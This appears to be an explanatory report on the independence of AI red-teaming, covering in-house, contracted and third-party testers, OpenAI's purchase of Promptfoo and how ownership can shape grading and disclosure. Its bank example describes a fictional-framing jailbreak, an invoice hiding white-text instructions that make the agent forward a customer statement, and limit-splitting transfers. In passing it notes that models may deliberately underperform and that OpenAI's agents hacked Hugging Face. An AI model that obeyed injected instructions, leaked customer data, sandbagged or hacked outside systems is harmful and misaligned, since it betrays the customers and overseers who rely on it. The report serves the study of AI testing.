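# Who Red-Teams AI Systems: The Independence of Vendor-Run and Third-Party Testing

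## What is vendor-run red-teaming, and what makes a tester independent?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking or provoking it to find flaws before others exploit them. The practice grew out of computer security, where companies have long paid people to break into their own networks. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper that proposes red-teaming by the public, a red team tries to see a system's whole "harm surface", roughly all the ways in which it could do damage. The field lacks a coherent theory, according to the same paper. Nobody can yet prove that a red team has looked everywhere, so the value of a clean result depends on who did the testing, how much time they had and how willing they were to report what they found.

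Much red-teaming is vendor-run, meaning that the developer, the company that trains the AI model, tests it with its own staff or the staff of a firm it has bought. Developers also hire outside firms, and some people test AI systems on their own initiative. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a field in which the developers of the most capable models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted.

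### A bank and its three testers

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, to handle its customer mailbox. The agent reads messages, looks up accounts and makes transfers of up to $500 without human approval. A developer supplies the model and the agent software. The bank connects them to its accounts and writes the rules on transfers.

The developer's own staff test the agent first, before any bank uses it. They write a program that sends it ten thousand hostile messages overnight. People can't read that many replies by morning, so a grader, a program that is often itself a language model, decides whether each attack succeeded. One message presents a request for help with money laundering as a scene from a novel, and the agent provides the help. The staff have found a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained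 it to refuse. (A universal jailbreak works on most such requests.) They retrain the model, and the fictional framing no longer works.

Next the developer hires a security firm for two weeks to attack the email tool. One of the firm's testers sends in an invoice with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the customer's latest statement to an outside address. The agent forwards it. In a prompt injection like this one, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them. The firm tells the developer, who repairs the tool and decides how much to say in public.

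Three months after the launch, a customer who is a security researcher repeatedly asks the agent to move $490 out of her account. Each request falls under the limit, and the agent never adds them up. Nobody invited her to test the agent. She writes to the bank and the developer, and publishes her findings a few weeks later.

All of these people found a flaw, meaning a reproducible way in which a system breaks its stated rules, leaks data or causes harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines the term more broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Reproducibility matters because a language model can answer the same input differently on different days. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards reports of flaws, accepts a prompt injection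 against the company's agents only if the attack works at least half the time.

The public will probably learn of the jailbreak or the invoice, if at all, through the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The customer's discovery came too late to be included in the card. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have adopted such documents unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

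### Testing a model and testing an application

The jailbreak was a flaw in the model, so it would have affected every other product that runs on that model. The repeated transfers were a flaw in the application, which includes the model and the tools, data and rules around it. Another bank with a daily transfer limit would not have had this problem. The invoice exploited both kinds of flaw, because the model treated a document as an instruction and the application let it send statements to strangers.

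Someone who red-teams only the model, by typing prompts at it, will miss part of what can go wrong. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that red teams go beyond automated tests of single messages and imitate the longer exchanges that real users have with a system in its setting. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding applied only to the version, setting and use that the tester examined. In their example, the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside check.

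Who should do the testing depends partly on who knows about each layer. The bank knows its own transfer rules, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies that deploy AI rarely get the information from developers that they would need to test it properly in place. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) still defend a focus on the developer, arguing that a repair there improves many downstream products and that an audit of a downstream company cannot be fully credible unless someone has also audited the underlying model. They accept that high-risk uses still need separate checks. The bank's case supports this, because although the developer's retraining protected it from the jailbreak, no test of the model would have found a gap in a rule that the bank wrote afterwards.

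### First, second and third parties

Longpre and colleagues place testing on a spectrum of independence from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). In first-party, or vendor-run, testing, the developer's own staff do the work, including the staff of any firm it has bought. In contracted testing, the developer chooses and pays an outside firm. In third-party testing, the developer neither pays the testers nor owns their firm, whether or not it invited them. An "outside tester" can be either contracted or third-party. If the bank had hired its own security firm, that firm would count as a third party from the developer's side, though the bank also has reasons to want its agent to pass.

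Developers use the words more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes all the outside assessors as "third party" and says the company offers them all compensation. The post's contract excerpts call the assessor "Supplier". System cards and press reports also often apply "third-party" to contracted firms. In an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI refers to "independent third party labs", including METR and Apollo Research, and says it includes their findings in its system cards where it can. The label does not show which of these labs accepted payment. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop asked for better terminology. From here on, this report uses "contracted tester" for any firm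 that the developer chooses and pays, whatever its contract or the system card calls it.

### Six questions about independence

Even with clear labels, the word "independent" is too broad. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates the authority to design a test from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Its opening case is a 2025 international exercise on testing AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that design authority without control of the infrastructure never gave more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition,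 which requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat its own tests. The distinction is still useful, and for testers of commercial AI it can be expanded into six questions, applied below to the bank's testers.

| | Developer's staff | Hired firm | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the tester? | The developer | The firm's shareholders | Nobody |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
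| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | The developer | She does |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer | The developer, by contract | She does |
| Who grants access? | The developer, to everything | The developer, for two weeks | The bank, as to any customer |
| Who controls publication? | The developer | The developer, by contract | She does, at some legal risk |

Ownership tends to settle the other five questions, since an owner can direct the staff, set their budget and decide what they disclose. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, is an example of such a change in ownership. A tester that the vendor doesn't own can be independent on some of the questions but not others, and real arrangements are less clear-cut than the bank's.

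OpenAI and METR differ on what counts as payment. OpenAI states that no payment ever depends on the result of an assessment and that some assessors decline the money. It also counts free use of its models as compensation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, has accepted no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" to run the companies' models, which it doesn't count as payment. Adan and colleagues take a middle position. They classify a philanthropic grant as money the tester controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under the tester's control, because the provider can withdraw them. It seems fairest to count METR as a third party that is independent of AI companies for pay but depends on them for access.

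Even a tester who takes no money from the developer can still depend on its invitation. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation usually happens when a developer opts in or commissions the work, and either way the developer controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and propose standard terms of engagement to prevent it. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

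Scope covers which version of a system a tester attacks, which harms count, how long the work lasts and which grader scores the results. Adan and colleagues list the choice of automated scorers among the powers of whoever sets the rules of an evaluation. That choice matters because if the grader does not count a leaked address as a leak, the results will show no such leaks, however many attacks are run. A contracted tester may have more freedom over scope than a volunteer. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories use their own methods, whereas an outsider who wants a reward from the company's bug bounty must find a problem on the company's list.

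Uninvited researchers have the least access, because they see only what a customer sees. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave some invited assessors versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff, may see even more. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to such arrangements in September 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

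AI companies can restrict what outside testers publish. The contract excerpts from OpenAI require the assessor to submit any publication for written approval, and they class results from unreleased models as the company's confidential information. METR negotiated better terms for a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could, however, redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the study silently before approving the use of that information. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships shaped some of its judgment calls. A tester can therefore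 have a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests even if it has no owner in the industry, takes no fee and gives them no veto over its text.

### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

One argument for vendor-run testing is that staff can examine a model while it is still in training, with access to all its internals and logs. Some experiments are hardly possible anywhere else. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into a dangerous tool for biology or hacking by attempting the retraining itself, at scale. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do this. It asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It says it changed the final procedure in response, and it published its reasons for not taking the rest of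 their advice. Staff can also fix the problems they find, while an uninvited outsider can only report them.

But insiders also have an interest in the release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They also point to groupthink, the habit in close teams of keeping doubts quiet, which can occur without bad faith. Outsiders have no launch date to protect, and they bring different knowledge. Longpre and colleagues stress that there are far more possible testers outside a company than inside it, and that developers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use their systems.

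Another argument for outside testing is its credibility with the public, which even the industry partly accepts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' association, grants that outside assessment can build confidence in safety claims and add independence of method, though only "where appropriate". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Advocacy on both sides deserves some discount, because OpenAI is describing its own programme and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems themselves and would gain from more demand for it.

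As Brundage and colleagues point out, a company's statements may rest on deep access but lack credibility, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack the access to judge the risk. Determining how much each side's limitation matters requires evidence, because arguments about incentives cannot settle it.

A developer's staff are faster before a release because they can start testing before anyone else has the model. Outside researchers may be faster after it, and Longpre and colleagues count speed among the strengths of third parties because they can respond quickly when a new problem emerges. But when outsiders test before release, some developers have given them very little time to finish, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

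## Which AI testing firms have been bought, and by whom?

In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a 23-person company whose software lets businesses red-team their own AI applications. Until then, Promptfoo's owners had been its founders and investors, none of whom sold a frontier model. Other testing firms have also been bought, mostly by security companies.

### What Promptfoo makes

Ian Webster started Promptfoo on nights and weekends while he led work on language models at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that ordinary security scanners could not address prompt injection or unauthorized promises to users in a model's output. The code repository dates from April 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Webster founded the company in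 2024 with Michael D'Angelo, a former vice-president of engineering at Smile Identity, an identity verification firm.

The free version of the software does two jobs, the first of which is ordinary evaluation. The user writes a file that lists prompts, the models to try them on and the rules for a good answer. Promptfoo then runs the tests and shows the results side by side. The bank from the earlier example could run a hundred old customer emails through two models before choosing one, then run them again after every update to check that the answers haven't got worse.

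Promptfoo's other use is red-teaming, in which it usually attacks a finished application through its chat window or programming interface. The user picks the risks to test for, each a plugin, and the strategies for delivering the attacks. Other language models then write the attacks and play a user or an intruder. According to The Next Web, when an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses that analysis to try something more damaging.

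Promptfoo's *Release Notes* illustrate the range of its testing tools in the months before the sale. One plugin checks whether a system collects personal data from children without a parent's consent, and others cover financial misconduct and telecommunications. A strategy called Hydra holds a conversation over several turns and adapts to the replies. Customers can read the grader's instructions, add their own rules and regrade an old scan without rerunning the attacks. A bank that thought the grader too lenient about leaked addresses could therefore change the rule itself, which it could not do if the instructions were hidden. Customers also get a risk score from 0 to 10, which they can use to block a release automatically.

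### The purchase

Promptfoo had raised about $23 million before the sale. The Next Web reports $5 million in seed money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and $18.4 million from a July 2025 round led by Insight Partners. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* gives a slightly higher total, $23.6 million.

Reports differ more on what the company was worth. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts it at $86 million after the July 2025 round, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* puts it at about $119 million. Both cite PitchBook, a database of private companies, and neither explains the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed the price it paid, which could be far from either figure.

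The user numbers conflict too. In July 2025, according to The Next Web, Promptfoo claimed more than 125,000 developers on its open-source tool and over 30 Fortune 500 companies on its paid platform. Eight months later, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500 relied on it. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, about four times the earlier number.

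Some of that may be growth, but the two counts probably measure different things. A company that runs the paid platform in production is a customer, whereas a "team" that relies on Promptfoo might be a few engineers using the free version. The number of active developers, 130,000, is also close to the previous year's 125,000, so it's hard to tell how much the regular user base had grown. All of these numbers come from Promptfoo or its buyer.

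OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March and said it would add Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents, making automated red-teaming a built-in function. It also promised to keep developing the open-source project. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said in a post on X that the project would keep its current licence and existing customers would keep their support.

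Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that it would go on supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", which is the more important promise for a business that uses several developers' models. D'Angelo repeated this in a LinkedIn post that CRN quotes. OpenAI's announcement does not mention rival models. The omission may mean nothing, since companies tend to write such announcements about their own products, but it leaves the commitment dependent on two people who now work for OpenAI.

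### What has happened to Promptfoo since

The deal appears to have closed within about a week of its announcement, which OpenAI had made subject to the usual closing conditions. In a note dated 16 March 2026 on the front page of its code repository, Promptfoo wrote that it "has joined OpenAI". This is the only dated sign that the deal closed. There does not seem to be a formal closing notice, and neither company has disclosed the terms.

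OpenAI has so far kept its promise on the licence, and Promptfoo still releases its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it. OpenAI cannot withdraw these terms from versions people already have, but it could put later versions under a different licence or stop publishing them. Development has also continued. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 tools, records a release on 25 October and a change to the code on 9 November. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month.

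Public interest in Promptfoo has also grown under OpenAI. Users of GitHub, which hosts the code, can star a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. ecosyste.ms counted about 22,000 stars for Promptfoo in early June 2026, and Agent Security Index counted about 27,000 in November. Developers do not seem to have abandoned the tool over its new owner, although starring a project takes little effort and people rarely remove their stars.

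It's less clear who controls the project now. D'Angelo said the existing team would maintain it and accept outside contributions, and The Next Web counted 248 contributors at the time of the sale. But contributors can only propose changes, which maintainers then accept or reject. No public information establishes whether anyone outside OpenAI can still approve changes.

Promptfoo still works with models from OpenAI's rivals. It advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Sacra, an investment research site, also lists Google, Mistral and Cohere among the supported providers. Before the sale, Promptfoo added rivals' new models quickly, and its release notes for November 2025 include both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Checking whether it is still as quick would require comparing its release history before and after March 2026. It is also unclear whether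 Promptfoo still publishes security reports on models from several developers. Those reports would be a better test of its independence, because supporting a rival's model commits OpenAI to very little, while publishing a report in which the rival does better might reduce OpenAI's sales.

The rivals whose systems are tested with Promptfoo are also listed as its users. The repository's description names OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Next Web adds Google, citing Promptfoo's website. If Anthropic and Google still use the tool, they now test their systems with software that a competitor owns. Their exposure is limited, since Promptfoo states that evaluations run entirely on the user's own machine.

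On 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own competing hosted service for testing prompts and models, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI scheduled Evals to become read-only for existing users on 31 October and to shut down on 30 November, according to Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*.

Customers who follow OpenAI's guide to the move have to rebuild each test by hand, and the company warns that some scores may change. It also tells them to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, particularly if the grader is a language model. Gonzales worries that an old test could stop running while the release pipeline still shows a pass.

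OpenAI has now sent its own Evals customers to Promptfoo, which is probably the best evidence that it intends to keep Promptfoo going outside Frontier. Those customers gain some freedom, because Promptfoo keeps their tests in a file that they hold and can use to test another company's model, whereas Evals kept the tests in OpenAI's dashboard. OpenAI also benefits, because its testing tool is the one they are most likely to use next.

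### Security companies and software platforms

Security companies have bought more testing firms than anyone else. On 2 November 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy two, Dreadnode and Fiddler AI. The Wall Street Journal reported prices of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, which CrowdStrike has not confirmed (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the quarter ending in January 2027.

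Dreadnode is more like Promptfoo than Fiddler is. Its platform runs more than 100 known attack methods, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, against models and agents before a company deploys them, and ranks the problems by severity. Fiddler also evaluates agents before deployment, but it mostly monitors them afterwards, tracing their decisions, flagging unusual behaviour and keeping records for auditors. If the reported prices are right, CrowdStrike is paying over four times as much for Fiddler as for Dreadnode. Dreadnode's price is close to the valuations reported for Promptfoo, so red-teaming firms like these are cheap for a large technology company to buy.

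A year earlier Zscaler, another security company, had announced its purchase of SPLX, which red-teams AI assistants and agents. Before that, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. The commercial logic is much the same in each case, because security companies already sell software that monitors customers' laptops and networks, and AI agents are another part of the network that can go wrong.

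Two other buyers sell general software platforms. Red Hat, best known for its business version of the Linux operating system, bought Chatterbox Labs. Anaconda, which distributes software for data science, announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI, which sells red-teaming for agents and filters that block bad outputs. Customers build AI applications on Red Hat's and Anaconda's platforms, as they do on OpenAI's Frontier, but neither company has a frontier model whose test results it needs to protect.

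The table covers deals announced from November 2025 to November 2026. The dates for SPLX and Enkrypt AI come from Agent Security Index.

| Announced | Buyer | Testing firm | Buyer's main business | Does the buyer train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Security | No |
| December 2025 | Red Hat | Chatterbox Labs | Software platform | No |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | AI models | Yes |
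| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Software platform | No |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode (not yet closed) | Security | No |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI (not yet closed) | Security | No |

A security company that owns an AI testing firm can have a commercial interest in the test results. It may also sell the filter that is supposed to stop the red team's attacks, in which case a clean result makes its own product look good. Alarming results could equally help it sell protection. But it has no particular reason to make one developer's model look safer than another's.

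### Meta and Scale AI

A frontier developer can also gain influence over a testing firm without buying all of it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale mainly prepared training data for AI developers, including several of Meta's direct competitors. It also evaluated their models and published rankings.

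Two of those competitors, OpenAI and Google, moved away from Scale. OpenAI wound down its work with the company, which it said it had begun doing before the deal, and Google reportedly planned to leave as well. They were mostly concerned about secrecy, because a company that prepares a developer's training data learns a lot about what the developer is trying to build. Their decisions are weaker evidence of whether they would have distrusted Scale's rankings.

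Promptfoo's customers have less reason to leave on those grounds, because they can run the tool on their own computers and inspect its code, while Scale's customers had to hand over their material. A business that shares its results through Promptfoo's paid cloud service is closer to the position of Scale's customers, because its list of unfixed flaws is then held by a company that may compete with its model supplier.

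### How common is purchase by a frontier developer?

Frontier developers seem to have rarely bought testing firms outright. Among the deals above, they bought only Promptfoo, while security companies have bought or are buying six firms, if Fiddler counts as a testing firm. Meta also bought a stake in Scale, though testing was a sideline there. Frontier developers could have acquired more firms than these deals show, because they can hire a small firm's whole staff without announcing a purchase, and nobody keeps a full register of such deals.

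The number of deals also understates how much testing software belongs to companies that make their own models. Of the ten open-source tools that Agent Security Index compares, four of the five with the most stars belong to such companies. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which has by far the most stars, and is the only one of the four that bought its tool from outside. Nvidia owns garak, Tencent owns AI-Infra-Guard and Microsoft owns PyRIT. The other tool, Giskard, belongs to a specialist testing company.

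Businesses that want to avoid such an owner still have some options. Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and AgentDojo comes from the university ETH Zurich, although AgentDojo is a research benchmark and would need more work from a bank's security team. Of the six commercial platforms in the same comparison, Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan remain independent. The other three, SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode, were all bought within about a year.

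## How can ownership by an AI developer change what a tester finds and reports?

A developer that buys a testing firm gains control over many small decisions, such as which systems the firm attacks and how it scores their answers. Any of these decisions can change what customers and the public learn, even if nobody asks the testers to hide a flaw. Promptfoo's documentation shows where OpenAI now has this control, but that is not evidence that OpenAI has misused it.

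### Targets and attacks

The simplest way for an owner to affect the findings is to choose what the firm tests. Before the sale, Promptfoo published *Foundation Model Security Reports* on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 Multimodal, and DeepSeek R1. An owner could end such work by giving the staff other projects. It could also publish reports on its rivals' models but not its own, which would mislead readers even if every report were accurate.

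OpenAI already limits the targets of its paid testing service. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for software developers, tells customers to submit only code and other assets they own or are authorized to test, which is a sensible rule for any tool that attacks its targets. But the guide also forbids customers to use the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. Read literally, this rule would require a bank to get OpenAI's permission to test its software supplier's code, even if the supplier had consented. If the supplier competed with OpenAI, OpenAI would decide whether a customer could examine a competitor's code. The guide refers people who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo, whose MIT licence has no such condition.

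The testing team also has to keep its library of attacks up to date, because developers train their models to resist the old ones. Suppose a new jailbreak works on the owner's latest model, but the team adds it to the library in March instead of January because the owner wanted something else done first. Without anyone falsifying anything, customers' scans would miss the jailbreak for those two months.

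Customers would struggle to notice a delay like this because many of Promptfoo's attacks run only on the company's servers, where changes do not have to appear in the public code. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, these server-only attacks include the plugins for harmful content and bias, the Hydra strategy, and the plugin for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that the bank's hired firm hid in an invoice. Two of the three default strategies named in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* also run only on the servers.

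### Grading and severity

According to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, the default grader is OpenAI's gpt-5. The same model writes the attacks by default, whatever system the customer is testing. A bank whose agent runs on gpt-5 could therefore have the same model writing the attacks, responding to them and grading the responses.

The grader's strictness can greatly change the measured success rate. If the bank's agent reveals the last four digits of a stranger's account number in 300 out of 1,000 attacks and nothing in the rest, the success rate is 30% under a strict grader and zero under one that ignores partial numbers.

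Promptfoo relied on OpenAI's models long before the purchase. Microsoft noted in its documentation for GenAIScript, a scripting tool that can run Promptfoo, that the grader required a model from OpenAI or from Microsoft's OpenAI service. Since the purchase, OpenAI has also employed the people who write the grader's instructions. Most customers probably keep the default, but they can add their own rules, replace the model and reverse individual verdicts. A suspicious customer could also grade the same answers again with another company's model and count the disagreements.

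Severity ratings give an owner another opportunity to influence what a tester reports. Promptfoo's public *Risk Scoring* formula adds up to 4 points for the impact of a type of flaw, up to 4 for how often the attack works, up to 1.5 for how easily a person could carry it out (the human factor), and up to 0.5 more if the attack is simple. In one example, a jailbreak extracts data in 7 out of 10 attempts. Its "high" impact adds 3 points, its success rate adds 1.5 + 2.5 × 0.7 = 3.25, and the human factor adds 0.94, for a total of 7.19. Promptfoo recommends fixing a flaw with that score within one to two weeks.

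If Promptfoo's staff had classed the impact as "medium", it would have added 2 points for a total of 6.19, which has a recommended time of 30 to 90 days. Promptfoo also suggests blocking a release when the whole system scores above 7. An agent with only this flaw would fail under the original classification but pass if the impact were classed as "medium".

Reasonable people could disagree about the class, and the guide itself is inconsistent. It lists data exfiltration among the "critical" types, worth 4 points, but scores this example as "high". It also labels a hiring bias example with a score of 5.65 as high risk, although that score is medium under its own bands. These are probably drafting errors, but they suggest that few people would notice if an owner lowered a finding's category.

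Customers can set their own severities, including in the free version's configuration file. But the labels also reach people who have never used Promptfoo. DefectDojo's flaw-tracking software imports the severity along with each failed test, according to its *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)*. A bank's engineers may therefore be deciding what to fix first based on ratings that OpenAI's staff assigned.

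### Telling the developer and telling the public

A tester can report a flaw to the developer, publish it, or do both. Ownership probably speeds up the private report, because the developer's own staff need no contract or disclosure form to talk to the engineers who train the model. Publication may delay a launch or embarrass the company, and the owner decides whether it happens. (It also has a good reason to wait, since publishing before a repair helps attackers.)

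Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that at least two of OpenAI's economists left as the company became more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings on AI's economic effects. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that his team was moving away from real research and towards promoting its employer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it is responsible for the technology it releases.

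Wired's account relies on four sources, and an economic forecast is more open to interpretation than a reproducible jailbreak. But a manager could easily apply Kwon's reasoning to a flaw and conclude that fixing it is all the company is obliged to do.

### A worked example of the decision to publish

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how ownership changes the calculation. Publishing a flaw would delay a product and cost the developer $10 million. If nobody publishes the flaw, there is a 20% chance that it surfaces later.

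An outside tester bears 5% of the delay cost, perhaps through lost business, so publishing costs it $0.5 million. If the flaw surfaces later and people learn that the tester kept quiet, the tester loses $5 million in reputation. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million, which is more than the cost of publishing, so the tester publishes.

A tester owned by the developer counts the full $10 million cost of publishing the flaw. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.2 × L, where 0.2 is the chance that the flaw surfaces anyway and L is the developer's loss if it does, including the damage to the testing firm's name. The tester publishes only if 0.2 × L exceeds $10 million, so L must be more than $50 million.

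| Who decides | Cost of publishing | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | $0.5 million | $1 million | Publish |
| Owner that would lose $20 million | $10 million | $4 million | Stay silent |
| Owner that would lose $60 million | $10 million | $12 million | Publish |

L covers lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, but not harm the developer never pays for. Suppose the flaw would cost banks and their customers $200 million, of which the developer would have to repay $20 million. The expected harm is 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million, four times the cost of the delay. But the developer compares the $10 million cost of the delay with its own expected loss of $4 million, and stays silent. The other $180 million doesn't affect its decision because other people bear it. A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would change its decision.

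The outside tester also leaves harm to others out of its decision. It publishes because it bears little of the delay cost and has a reputation to protect. It would stay silent if it bore more than 10% of that cost, or if its reputation were worth less than $2.5 million. An outside tester that depends heavily on the developer can therefore behave much like an owned one.

The developer could also repair the flaw without announcing it. If a quiet repair costs $2 million and removes the risk, the owner that stands to lose $20 million will pay for it, because the repair costs less than the expected loss of $4 million. The repair makes its customers safer, but customers whom the flaw has already exposed don't find out, and neither do other developers whose models may have the same problem.

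The probability of 0.2 depends partly on how many other people are looking for the flaw. If the developer has bought one of the few firms able to find it, the probability might fall to 0.1, and the developer would publish only if it stood to lose more than $100 million. With many capable outsiders, the probability might be 0.5 and the threshold $20 million. Outside testers can therefore make a developer more candid even about flaws those testers haven't found yet.

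### Jobs

Real testers also have consciences, and some would insist on disclosure whatever the calculation. After a purchase, however, the developer can fire them.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides. Korbak had been the technical contact for two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a software company. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied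 sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either. A cautious employee might therefore say less to METR now, even if OpenAI's account is true.

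Some evidence points the other way. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose evaluators would work inside the company.

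None of the three worked for a firm that OpenAI had bought, but Promptfoo's engineers are now in the same position. In 2025, a Promptfoo engineer who annoyed OpenAI still had an employer that also served OpenAI's rivals.

### What rivals will share

Anthropic and Google can use Promptfoo's free code without OpenAI's permission. According to The Next Web, developers adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to their community rather than to any single vendor. But for deeper testing, a rival would have to give an unreleased model or a list of unfixed flaws to testers who now work for OpenAI. Scale AI's customers had a similar worry after Meta bought its stake in the company.

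Even the free tool can send more to OpenAI than its users may expect. Promptfoo runs ordinary evaluations on the user's own machine, but red-teaming works differently. By default, if the user has no OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo writes the attacks and grades the answers on its own servers, which receive a description of the application, the prompts and the target's responses. If the user supplies an OpenAI key, the work goes through the user's OpenAI account instead. An OpenAI rival can avoid both routes by choosing another provider and leaving out the attacks that only run through Promptfoo's servers, but this makes the test less thorough.

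If rivals do hold back, the public loses comparisons between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports how four developers' safeguards against dangerous misuse performed under identical conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the testers broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If OpenAI had owned the testers, xAI and Google could have dismissed the result as marketing, however careful the work was. The group also found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and it built a proposed minimum standard from defences that other developers already use. A tester that sees only its owner's systems is much less likely to discover that a competitor has solved the problem.

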